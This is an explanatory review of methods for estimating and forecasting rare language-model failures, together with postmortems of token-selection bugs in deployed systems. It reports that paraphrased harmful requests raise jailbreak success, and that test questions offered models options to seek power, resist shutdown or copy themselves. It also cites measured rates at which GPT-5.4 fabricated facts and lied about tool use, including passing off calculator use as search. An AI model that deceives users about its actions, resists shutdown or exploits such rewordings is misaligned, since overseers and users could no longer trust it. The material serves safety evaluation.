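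Another method from physics, weighted ensemble sampling, extends many partial responses in parallel. It copies the ones that seem to be heading towards the rare event and divides each one's weight among its copies. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) used the model's internal activations to choose which responses to copy. For an event with a probability of 9 in 100,000 by direct sampling, the estimates from ten versions of the method were off by 11% to 45%. In eight of the ten, the reported spread was larger than the estimate, so a single run could be much further off.

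### Typical examples of a rare behaviour

Developers who want to prevent a failure also need to know what it usually looks like. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different methods produce typical examples of a rare behaviour. The target is the ideal altered model described above, which produces only failures, in the right proportions.

To find out what the right proportions were, they sampled 50 million responses to each of 20 real user prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. The responses had at most 50 tokens, drawn at T = 1 without truncation. A program checked all one billion of them for seven behaviours:

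- an em dash
- a Chinese character
- a mention of ChatGPT
- a particular swear word
- a mention of goblins
- a phrase of the form "it's not X, it's Y"
- the same word three or more times in a row

For each behaviour, Xun and colleagues took the prompts with at least 500 examples and chose those on which the behaviour was rarest, of middling frequency and most common. This gave 21 tasks, with probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

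A method has to build a sampler that shows the behaviour in at least 10% of its responses. Two scores then compare the sampler's examples with real ones:

`forward = average over real examples of ln(real probability / sampler's probability)`

`reverse = average over the sampler's examples of ln(sampler's probability / real probability)`

Both scores use probabilities among responses that show the behaviour, and both are zero for a perfect sampler. A high forward score means the sampler rarely produces some typical examples, and a high reverse score means it produces unrealistic ones. A score of 3 corresponds to a factor of about 20, and a score of 25 to a factor of about 70 billion. Xun and colleagues capped the forward score at 50.

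One task was the question "what does 'get sandbagged' mean?", which the model answers with the swear word about once in 18,000 responses:

| Method | Model runs to build the sampler | Forward score | Reverse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on real examples | 3.7 million | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| One instruction to use the word | 0 | 16.3 | 23.1 |
| Best of 1,024 machine-written instructions | 19,000 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
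| Steering | 33,000 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

A typical real example is an ordinary explanation of the phrase that happens to include the swear word, but the steered model mostly produced strings of broken words that included it.

Results on the other tasks were similar. Instructions and steering took little compute but hardly improved after about 100,000 model runs. Fine-tuning kept improving and caught up with them after about a million. At around 500,000 runs, fine-tuning averaged 10.0 on the forward score and 17.2 on the reverse score, while the best results from five more elaborate training methods were 13.5 and 19.2. Xun and colleagues conclude that no method they tested is both efficient and faithful.

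### What the scores mean for estimates

These scores also show how well a sampler would work for importance sampling. The number of draws needed for an accurate estimate is roughly

`exp(forward score) / share of draws that show the behaviour`

In the swear-word task, the formula gives about 120 draws for the fine-tuned sampler and nearly 300 billion, far more than plain sampling would need, for the best of the 1,024 instructions. With too few draws, the estimate is usually too low, as in the example with two kinds of failure. Xun and colleagues confirmed this with 960 draws from each of 4,968 samplers. For samplers that needed fewer than 960 draws according to the formula, the median estimate was 7% too low. Estimates from the other samplers were mostly too low, and the error was larger for samplers that needed more draws.

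Even at its largest budget, fine-tuning gave estimates that were off by a factor of about four on average. A tester who only wants the probability would do better to count failures in ordinary responses. In the swear-word task, fine-tuning began with about three million ordinary responses, which would contain around 170 real examples, and counting those would give the probability to within about 8%. Fine-tuning on them is useful only for producing more examples.

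The poor results for steering are compatible with the savings that Angell and colleagues found. Steering met the 10% requirement on 12 of the 21 tasks and failed every time on the other nine, including all those about ChatGPT, goblins and "it's not X, it's Y". Its success depended more on the behaviour than on how rare the behaviour was. Refusals may be unusually easy to steer because they depend so much on the first few words, whereas a mention of goblins can appear anywhere in a response.

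The 10% requirement also means that a sampler must make the rarest behaviours 10,000 times as common, although a smaller change might give better estimates. When Xun and colleagues lowered the requirement to 1%, fine-tuning's average scores fell from 10.0 to 4.6 and from 17.2 to 7.4. Mixing in the original model and switching back to it, as Angell and colleagues do, improved both average scores for every method combined with these techniques.

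Harder tests gave worse results. Instructions and steering still scored badly on two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters. Xun and colleagues also tried two behaviours that only a language model could judge, in responses of up to 2,048 tokens from the small model: claiming to have a physical body and encouraging the user to commit suicide. Every method did worse on these than on the main tasks, although neither behaviour was especially rare, at 9 and 2 in 10,000 respectively. One reason is that differences between the sampler and the original model add up over the tokens of a long response.

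## Forecasting failures across many prompts

The methods in the previous section estimate the failure probability of a single prompt. A deployed model receives millions of different prompts, and two prompts that ask for the same thing can have very different failure probabilities. To forecast failures in deployment, a developer needs to know how these probabilities vary across prompts, including untested ones.

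### How much the wording matters

Angell and colleagues asked Grok-3, a model from xAI, for 25 paraphrases of each request in StrongREJECT. They wanted ordinary rewordings, not jailbreaks. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four requests, which left 309. They then used importance sampling to estimate the failure probability of each wording. For two requests selected at random, the estimates were:

| Request | Model | Original wording | Most dangerous of 25 rewordings |
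|---|---|---|---|
| First | Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion | 0.15% |
| First | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 in 10 million | 0.14% |
| First | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Second | Phi-4 | 9.3 in 10 million | 19% |
| Second | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% |
| Second | Qwen2.5-7B | 2 in 10,000 | 45% |

For the first request, each model had a different worst wording, so a prompt that is dangerous for one model may be much safer for another.

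Greedy decoding would not reveal many of these changes, because a harmless response remains more likely than a harmful one in every row. If a single token determined whether Llama refused or complied, the change on the first request would be a shift of about 9 logits, and refusal would still lead by more than 6. Even if 100 responses were sampled for Llama's worst wording, all of them would be harmless 87% of the time.

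Selecting the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect, but the comparison described earlier, which used 100 responses per wording, confirmed that it is real. As with Llama-3.1-8B, the worst paraphrase raised the share of requests that drew a harmful response, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Some of the increase may come from paraphrases that changed the request. One published example leaves out the violence that the original asked for, and a model could reasonably be more helpful with the milder version.

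Because of these differences, a precise estimate for one prompt can be very inaccurate for a deployment. Suppose users phrase a request in 25 equally common ways. One wording fails 28% of the time, and each of the others fails once in 10 million. The average failure probability is then 1.1%. A tester who picked one wording at random would have a 96% chance of getting an estimate about 100,000 times too low.

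### Three measures of deployment risk

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to forecast the risk from many prompts by testing far fewer. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, define three measures for a deployment with n prompts:

- Worst-prompt risk is the highest failure probability of any of the n prompts.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
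- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each prompt once, or `1 - (1 - q(x_1)) × ... × (1 - q(x_n))`.

The measures can disagree sharply. Here are two invented deployments of 10,000 prompts each:

| Measure | One prompt fails 60% of the time, the rest never | Every prompt fails 0.01% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk | 60% | 0.01% |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
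| Aggregate risk | 60% | 63% |

A developer could remove the risk in the first deployment by finding and fixing one prompt, but in the second no prompt stands out, and nearly all the risk comes from unlucky sampling. Jones and colleagues found the second pattern in their data, where aggregate risk could be high even though no single prompt had a high failure probability.

All three forecasts use the tail quantile Q(n), the failure probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds:

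`P(q(x) ≥ Q(n)) = 1/n`

Q(n) is the forecast of worst-prompt risk. The forecast behaviour frequency is 1/n, where n is the value at which Q(n) equals the threshold. To forecast aggregate risk, a simulation draws a failure probability for each prompt, using measured values for common prompts and forecast values for rarer ones.

### Extending a straight line

A test of 1,000 prompts contains about one prompt from the top 0.1%, and probably none from the top 0.001%. To extrapolate to these rarer prompts, Jones and colleagues first convert each failure probability to a score:

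`s = -ln(-ln q)`

A failure probability of 0.0001 has a score of -2.2, 0.5 has a score of 0.37, and 0.99 has a score of 4.6. The score has no upper limit, so a tester can extend a line through the scores without ever predicting a probability above one.

Let S(s) be the share of prompts that score above s. The method assumes that for high scores

`ln S(s) = a × s + b`

with a negative slope a, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Ordinary least-squares regression on the ten highest scores in the test gives a and b. The score that one prompt in n exceeds has S(s) = 1/n, so

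`-ln n = a × s + b`

`s = -(ln n + b) / a`

The paper by Jones and colleagues prints this last formula with ln n - b, which does not follow from the line before it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give it with the plus sign. Converting the score back to a probability gives

`-ln Q(n) = exp(b/a) × n^(1/a)`

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies -ln Q(n) by the same factor.

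Suppose the top 1% of prompts have failure probabilities of at least 0.000001, and the top 0.1% have at least 0.0001. Then -ln Q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a drop of one third. The forecast assumes that it will fall by another third with every further tenfold increase:

| One prompt in | -ln Q | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
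| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 0.45 |

For this line, a is -5.68 and b is -19.5. Using the wrong sign for b would change the forecast for one prompt in 10,000 from 0.002 to 0.99.

The argument for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies rare extremes. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws tends to follow one of three families of distribution. One is the Gumbel distribution, which is also the distribution of the noise in the Gumbel-max procedure. Its upper tail is exponential, so the logarithm of S is a straight line there.

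The theory does not establish that the scores belong to this family. Jones and colleagues argue that they do by analogy with training, in which a model's loss falls predictably with more optimisation. Looking for the worst of a growing number of prompts is also a form of optimisation. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but only tests can show whether it works.

### How accurate the forecasts were

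The main tests concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts designed to extract the information. The tests covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others.

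Sampling enough responses to each prompt would have taken too much computation. Most of the tests therefore used the probability of one fixed sentence containing harmful information, which can be calculated from the model's token probabilities in a single run. The tests of behaviour frequency used the probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it.

For comparison, Jones and colleagues also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. They call this the log-normal method, because it makes -ln q log-normal. It uses typical prompts to predict extreme ones, whereas the straight-line fit uses only the ten highest scores. The average errors, in orders of magnitude, were:

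| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across settings, 72% of the worst-prompt forecasts were that close. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so some misses must have been very large. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000.

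The fit depends on few prompts, which is one source of error. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as one that about 1 prompt in 1,000 exceeds. By chance, that score could easily be one that 1 prompt in 270 exceeds, or only 1 in 40,000. For behaviour frequency, averaging the forecasts from many test sets roughly halved the error, measured in orders of magnitude, but a developer with only one test set can't do this.

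The straight-line forecasts of worst-prompt risk were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. The worst of n prompts exceeds the true Q(n) about 63% of the time, so even a perfect forecast of Q(n) would usually be too low. The straight line therefore overestimates Q(n) more often than it appears to under the 50% benchmark that Jones and colleagues use for an unbiased method.

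The fixed sentence is a proxy for harm, since a model can give the same information in other words. A prompt might make those other wordings more likely without raising its score. To check the method without the fixed sentence, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. The method's average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5.

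That figure is not directly comparable with the errors in the table, because the probabilities were much higher and the forecasts covered at most 10,000 prompts. Using the highest probability in the test set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47. When the highest test probability was below 50% but a deployment prompt exceeded 50%, the straight line predicted this 75% of the time. A developer would also need to know how often it gives false alarms.

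Estimating each prompt's failure probability by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. It also creates a problem for the fit, because a prompt with no observed failures has an estimated probability of zero and therefore no finite score. Angell and colleagues and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) both point out that more efficient estimates would help.

### Choices between two actions

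Jones and colleagues also tested misaligned actions, where the user is not trying to cause harm. They generated about 100,000 system prompts (instructions a developer puts before a conversation) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered two-option questions in which one option involved seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The failure probability was the probability that the model chose that option.

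The average error for worst-prompt risk was 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The errors were 0.19 and 0.28, respectively, for questions where no system prompt in the test set made the misaligned option more likely than not. The two methods did about equally well on combined scores for sets of ten questions.

The forecasts of behaviour frequency used a threshold of 50%. With only two options, greedy decoding chooses the misaligned one above that threshold. Their error was 1.05 orders of magnitude, compared with 4.10 for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues caution that the questions were synthetic and that a model's answers to them may not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

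### Forecasting new wordings of known requests

In a separate test, Angell and colleagues forecast the worst-prompt risk without fitting a line. They randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to a test set and used it to predict the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a failure probability of at most τ, the forecast for n new prompts is

`P(worst prompt exceeds τ) = 1 - F(τ)^n`

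The forecasts agreed well with the results at different thresholds. The problem was much easier than the one Jones and colleagues tackled, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. The formula can't forecast anything worse than the test set contains. If no test prompt exceeds τ, then F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of prompts.

The random split also put paraphrases of the same request in both sets. With 25 paraphrases per request, the chance that a given request had no paraphrases in the test set was about 1 in 7,500. The result therefore shows that failure probabilities for some wordings help predict those for other wordings of the same requests. It provides little evidence about requests that nobody has tested.

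### When the line is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the straight-line method on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They counted a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The method underestimated worst-prompt risk for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

One example, chosen to illustrate a large error, used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude). The method can therefore fail even when the deployment set is less than ten times as large as the test set.

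Their analysis divides the error into three main parts:

1. Chance affects which scores appear in the test set. With a ten-point fit, this tends to make the forecast too high.
2. The true relationship may be curved. If scores rise faster than the line as prompts become rarer, the forecast is too low, and if they rise more slowly, it is too high.
3. Deployment may include a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that is missing from the test set. This makes the forecast too low.

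The upward bias in the first part comes from how the fit assigns a rarity to each score. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but on a logarithmic scale its average rarity is about one in 1,780. The error is much smaller for the tenth-highest score, which the fit treats as one in 100 instead of one in 105. Scores therefore appear to rise faster with rarity than they do. This probably helps explain why most of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too high. Schwarzer and Niekum show that other ways of assigning rarities can remove the bias, though not the random error.

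No method of fitting can remove the third part. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 uses an unusual attack that often succeeds. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of including none of these, while a deployment of 100,000 prompts will include about 20. If the test includes none, its scores describe only the other prompts, so the line can fit those scores perfectly and still leave out the risk from the attack.

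This may be why the two studies found errors in opposite directions. In the main misuse tests, all the prompts for each substance came from a single set of instructions, while real conversations are more varied. The newer study is also limited because it used one dataset of natural prompts and looked only at the first token of each response.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. Training can reduce this error by making the model worse, so their main method only allows changes that would lower a prompt's risk score. In one run without this restriction, the error fell, but the highest probability of revealing a secret password rose from 0.11 to over 0.5.

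With the restriction, the squared error in the password task fell by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training. A gentler version of the restriction reduced the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. A model could also lower its score by moving the failure to a later token, which the score doesn't measure. To check for this, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer responses from a model with 4 billion parameters. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them, and the trained model in none. The researchers have not tried the method on models with more than 8 billion parameters.

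### When the prompts change

Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and did not study attackers who adapt. A service that tests 1,000 prompts and receives a billion has to extrapolate over six orders of magnitude, so the last row of the worked example relies on the untested assumption that forecasts hold over that range.

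An attacker can reword a promising prompt and keep the best version, so their prompts are not independent draws. In the examples from Angell and colleagues where the original estimate was above zero, the best of 25 paraphrases raised the failure probability by three to eight orders of magnitude. A determined attacker could therefore do better than the straight-line forecast predicts for the same number of attempts.

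A change in ordinary prompts can also make a forecast less accurate. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts for their password task only from the mildest kind of attack, the squared error was 4.5 times as large. They also prove that two distributions of risk scores can be almost identical by standard statistical measures but have very different extremes.

The choice of prompts matters even when no extrapolation is involved. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often random strings of tokens cause extremely long or repetitive responses. The method works in stages, keeping the worst prompts at each one. If each of three stages keeps the worst 10% of prompts, and 20% of the next group reach the target length or repetitiveness, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000. The results varied substantially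 with the model used to generate the strings. Eshra and colleagues describe these estimates as reference measurements for comparing models, not estimates of what happens in deployment.

OpenAI has measured how much real prompts change between releases. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replaced the last response in past ChatGPT conversations with one from a new model and counted failures. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, then compared the forecasts with the rates in its real traffic after release. Across several GPT-5 models, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

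The largest error for GPT-5.4, a factor of 21, was for a behaviour in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 both old conversations from GPT-5.2 and new ones from its own deployment. Switching between the two sets changed the failure rates by a factor of at most about 2.5. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live system, such as tools that behaved differently.

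This is encouraging evidence that ordinary ChatGPT traffic changes slowly, but it doesn't show that the extremes are stable. OpenAI says not to expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A new attack could make up one message in a million and hardly affect the rates that Williams and colleagues measured, yet cause most of the worst failures. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to track the highest failure probabilities after release and updating the forecast as new kinds of prompt appear.

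## Faults in token selection in deployed systems

The estimates and forecasts so far assume that the software draws each token with the probability the model gives it. In deployed systems, bugs have sometimes broken this assumption by corrupting the probabilities or the list of candidates. The resulting output can look like an unlucky draw, but lowering the temperature may not prevent it.

### Nonsense from ChatGPT

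On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began giving nonsensical answers, and users posted screenshots of them, as Gizmodo reported. OpenAI (2024) traced the fault to an optimisation that introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses tokens. The company's inference kernels gave incorrect results on certain GPU configurations. The software represents each token by a number, and the model "chose slightly wrong numbers". Neighbouring numbers can stand for unrelated words, so a small error in the number can produce a completely different word.

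According to OpenAI's status page, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), the company began investigating at 11:40 p.m. and identified the problem seven minutes later. It declared ChatGPT normal at 7:14 the next morning. The nonsensical responses may have stopped earlier, because OpenAI had moved from fixing the problem to monitoring it by 12:59 a.m.

OpenAI's write-up does not make clear exactly what failed. In the LessWrong thread *Can someone explain to me what went wrong with ChatGPT*, a reader asked whether the software had picked the wrong tokens or had converted the right ones into the wrong words. OpenAI's wording suggests that it picked the wrong tokens, but the kernels could have either miscalculated the logits or sampled incorrectly from correct ones.

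### Thai characters in English answers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's responses worse in August and early September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers, and the other two affected token selection.

On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the servers that run its API on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change. It did not affect people who used Claude through other companies' platforms.

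Lowering the temperature does little to protect against a fault of this kind. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a Thai token's logit is normally 20 below the top token's, which gives it odds of 2 in a billion relative to the top token at T = 1. If a fault raises its logit by 19, the odds become 37% at T = 1 and 14% at T = 0.5. If the fault raises the logit by more than 20, greedy decoding picks the Thai token every time.

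### How the most probable token disappeared

The other fault removed good tokens from the list of candidates. Anthropic uses top-p sampling, typically with p at 0.99 or 0.999. In the parking example at T = 1, either setting would exclude only "soup". Top-p sampling requires the software to sort the tokens by probability, which is complicated when a model runs across tens of chips. Anthropic therefore used an approximate top-k operation, which finds the most probable tokens quickly but may make errors among the least probable ones, though errors there should hardly matter.

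The fault developed over nine months, according to Anthropic:

1. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. They added a workaround.
2. In August 2025, they traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. The model computed its probabilities in bf16, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, ran some operations in fp32 to save time. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token sometimes disagreed, and the token disappeared from consideration.
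3. On August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both dates), Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the mismatch. The engineers removed the workaround because they believed it was no longer necessary.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in the approximate top-k operation. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.
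5. Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12. It then switched to an exact top-k operation and ran more of the calculation in fp32.

A mismatch in precision can eliminate the leading token, as a simplified example shows. Suppose one operation finds that the largest probability is 0.4012 in fp32, and another keeps every token whose probability is at least 0.4012. If the second operation uses bf16 probabilities, the leading token's probability is rounded to 0.4004 and the token is dropped. The rounding differences described earlier can only reverse near-ties, but this mismatch can remove the leading token even when its margin is large.

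If the software drops the modal token m and rescales the rest, the probability of every other token i becomes

`new p_i = p_i / (1 - p_m)`

In the parking example, removing "garage", which has 50% of the probability, makes every other token twice as likely, and most continuations still make sense. After "The opposite of hot is", removing "cold", which has 98%, makes every other token 50 times as likely. Where the most likely token has 99.9%, the factor is 1,000. The fault therefore does the most damage where one token has nearly all the probability, such as at a closing bracket in a line of code. Greedy decoding would not help, because it would select the second-ranked token.

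The bug was hard to pin down because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic confirmed the fault only for Haiku 3.5. User reports about Opus 3 were consistent with it. The engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. Exact top-k turned out to be only slightly slower.

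### Why the tests missed the faults

Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers do spot checks, and deploys the change to a small group. These checks did not show the problems that users were reporting. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Suppose a fault affects 1% of responses and spoils half of those that would have been correct. A model that normally scores 80% on a benchmark would then score 0.4 percentage points lower. With 500 questions, the standard error of the score is 1.8 points, so the drop can't be distinguished from noise. For the drop to be twice the standard error of the difference between the old and new versions' scores, each version would have to answer about 80,000 questions.

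Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes, as the models in the single-token experiments sometimes did, so a response with a bad token in the middle can still earn full marks. The top-k bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, so tests at other sizes could not trigger it. Each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which made the user reports look like random variation. Engineers had few examples to study because Anthropic's privacy rules limited their access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

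Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Testing for a specific symptom is far more sensitive than comparing benchmark scores. Normal English answers contain almost no Thai characters, so if a fault puts them in 1% of answers, a test of 500 answers has a 99% chance of catching it. But a test for odd characters can't detect a fault that replaces the best token with an ordinary English word. For other faults, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken implementations, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also promised better tools for investigating user reports.

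### Similar symptoms with other causes

In 2025, some answers from OpenAI's coding agent Codex switched language mid-sentence, in one case from English to Korean. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) traces this to a bug in constrained sampling, which bars tokens that would break a required format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those the model had learned from, and affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Once such a sequence was in the context, the model may have given Korean words a high probability. The sampler would then have drawn those words correctly from probabilities that the earlier fault had distorted.

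In 2026, Z.ai investigated garbled text and rare characters that its GLM-5 model produced in coding work. Its engineers could reproduce the problem only by imitating production servers under heavy load, where it appeared in 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests. They traced it to how the servers managed the key-value cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for the context.

A cache fault can also produce fluent text from another customer's request. *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises a report by Cloudflare, which runs models for its customers. Between August 27 and September 9, 2026, 155 answers from GLM-5.3 contained text from other customers' requests. All were responses to prompts of more than 681,280 tokens, the capacity of the cache on the GPUs processing them. Cloudflare had configured the model to accept up to 1,048,576 tokens, wrongly assuming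 that the serving software would reject prompts too long for the cache. The fault was in the context, not in token selection.

Some complaints about quality have nothing to do with the servers. In March and April 2026, users reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three product changes:

- a lower default for how much the model reasons
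- a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning
- an instruction to write less

The software that runs the model was unaffected. As in 2025, the company's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and the complaints were hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback. A broader evaluation later showed that the instruction to write less had lowered performance by 3%. Reports that a model has become worse are therefore weak evidence of a fault in token selection.

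### Telling a fault from an unlucky draw

A correctly working sampler will also occasionally draw a harmful or nonsensical token. To tell such a draw from a fault, an engineer needs the context, the token probabilities and the sampling noise. The engineer can recompute the probabilities with software known to work. If the same noise then selects the same token, the draw was correct.

A truncation rule can make the check simpler. With top-p at 0.99, a working sampler can never draw a token if the more probable tokens already add up to 99%, so a log that shows such a token being drawn proves there is a fault.

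Outsiders can rarely do any of this, because users see only the text and published logs seldom include token probabilities or seeds. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, has an entry on the ChatGPT incident, but the press coverage and brief OpenAI explanation it reproduces don't contain enough information to replay a response.

Without the probabilities, it is hard to tell whether even a bizarre token came from a fault or a correct draw. Suppose a fault puts a Thai word into one in 10,000 English answers, each 500 tokens long. If Thai tokens have a combined probability of one in a billion at each position, correct draws produce a Thai word in about one in 2 million answers, so the fault is 200 times as likely to be the cause. If their combined probability is one in a million, correct draws produce a Thai word in about one in 2,000 answers, and a correct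 draw is five times as likely as the fault to be the cause.

The timing of failures gives outsiders some evidence of whether a fault or ordinary sampling caused them. A fault usually starts with a software update and ends with a fix, and it may affect only one platform. Unlucky draws from an unchanged model continue at a steady rate if the prompts stay similar. If a company that normally finds one garbled response in 10,000 found five among 1,000 responses in one week, the chance of that many or more from ordinary sampling would be about 1 in 13 million. Developers can also link failures to particular machines. Tibo describes a feedback command that let engineers trace a reported conversation to the hardware that produced it.

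Published cases are a biased sample of failures. Users notice a Thai word in an English sentence, but if a fault changed "20" to "30" in a calculation, they would probably take it for an ordinary mistake. A developer who traces a bad response to an unlucky draw by a working sampler has no bug to fix and little reason to publish a postmortem, so the lack of such postmortems is no evidence that such draws are uncommon. Many reports also omit the failure rate. OpenAI gave none for the 2024 incident, and Anthropic gave percentages for its routing fault but not for the two faults in token selection.

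### Rates in production traffic

OpenAI has published rates of rare behaviour in ordinary use, whatever the cause. As part of their work on forecasting, Williams and colleagues had a model grade real ChatGPT responses. These are some of the rates per 100,000 responses from the reasoning versions of four models:

| Content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
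| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

Some forms of dishonesty were more common. For GPT-5.4, the grader found fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 responses and lies about tool use in 207.

False positives could account for part of these figures, as with any automatic judge. The data also exclude business customers, API traffic, Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

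Averages over a whole deployment can hide a temporary fault. If a fault doubled the rate of a failure for three days out of 60, the average would rise by only 5%. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, but they caution that OpenAI also changed its system prompts during that time.

Outside researchers can't repeat these measurements because the conversations are private, but they can have a model answer prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. On average, estimates based on WildChat differed from the production rates by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent conversations. A test like this covers only the servers that handle its prompts, so it could easily miss a fault on other hardware.

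These rates don't distinguish between unlucky draws and prompts that reliably cause a failure. OpenAI could tell them apart by rerunning the prompts that produced flagged responses, as described earlier for small tests.
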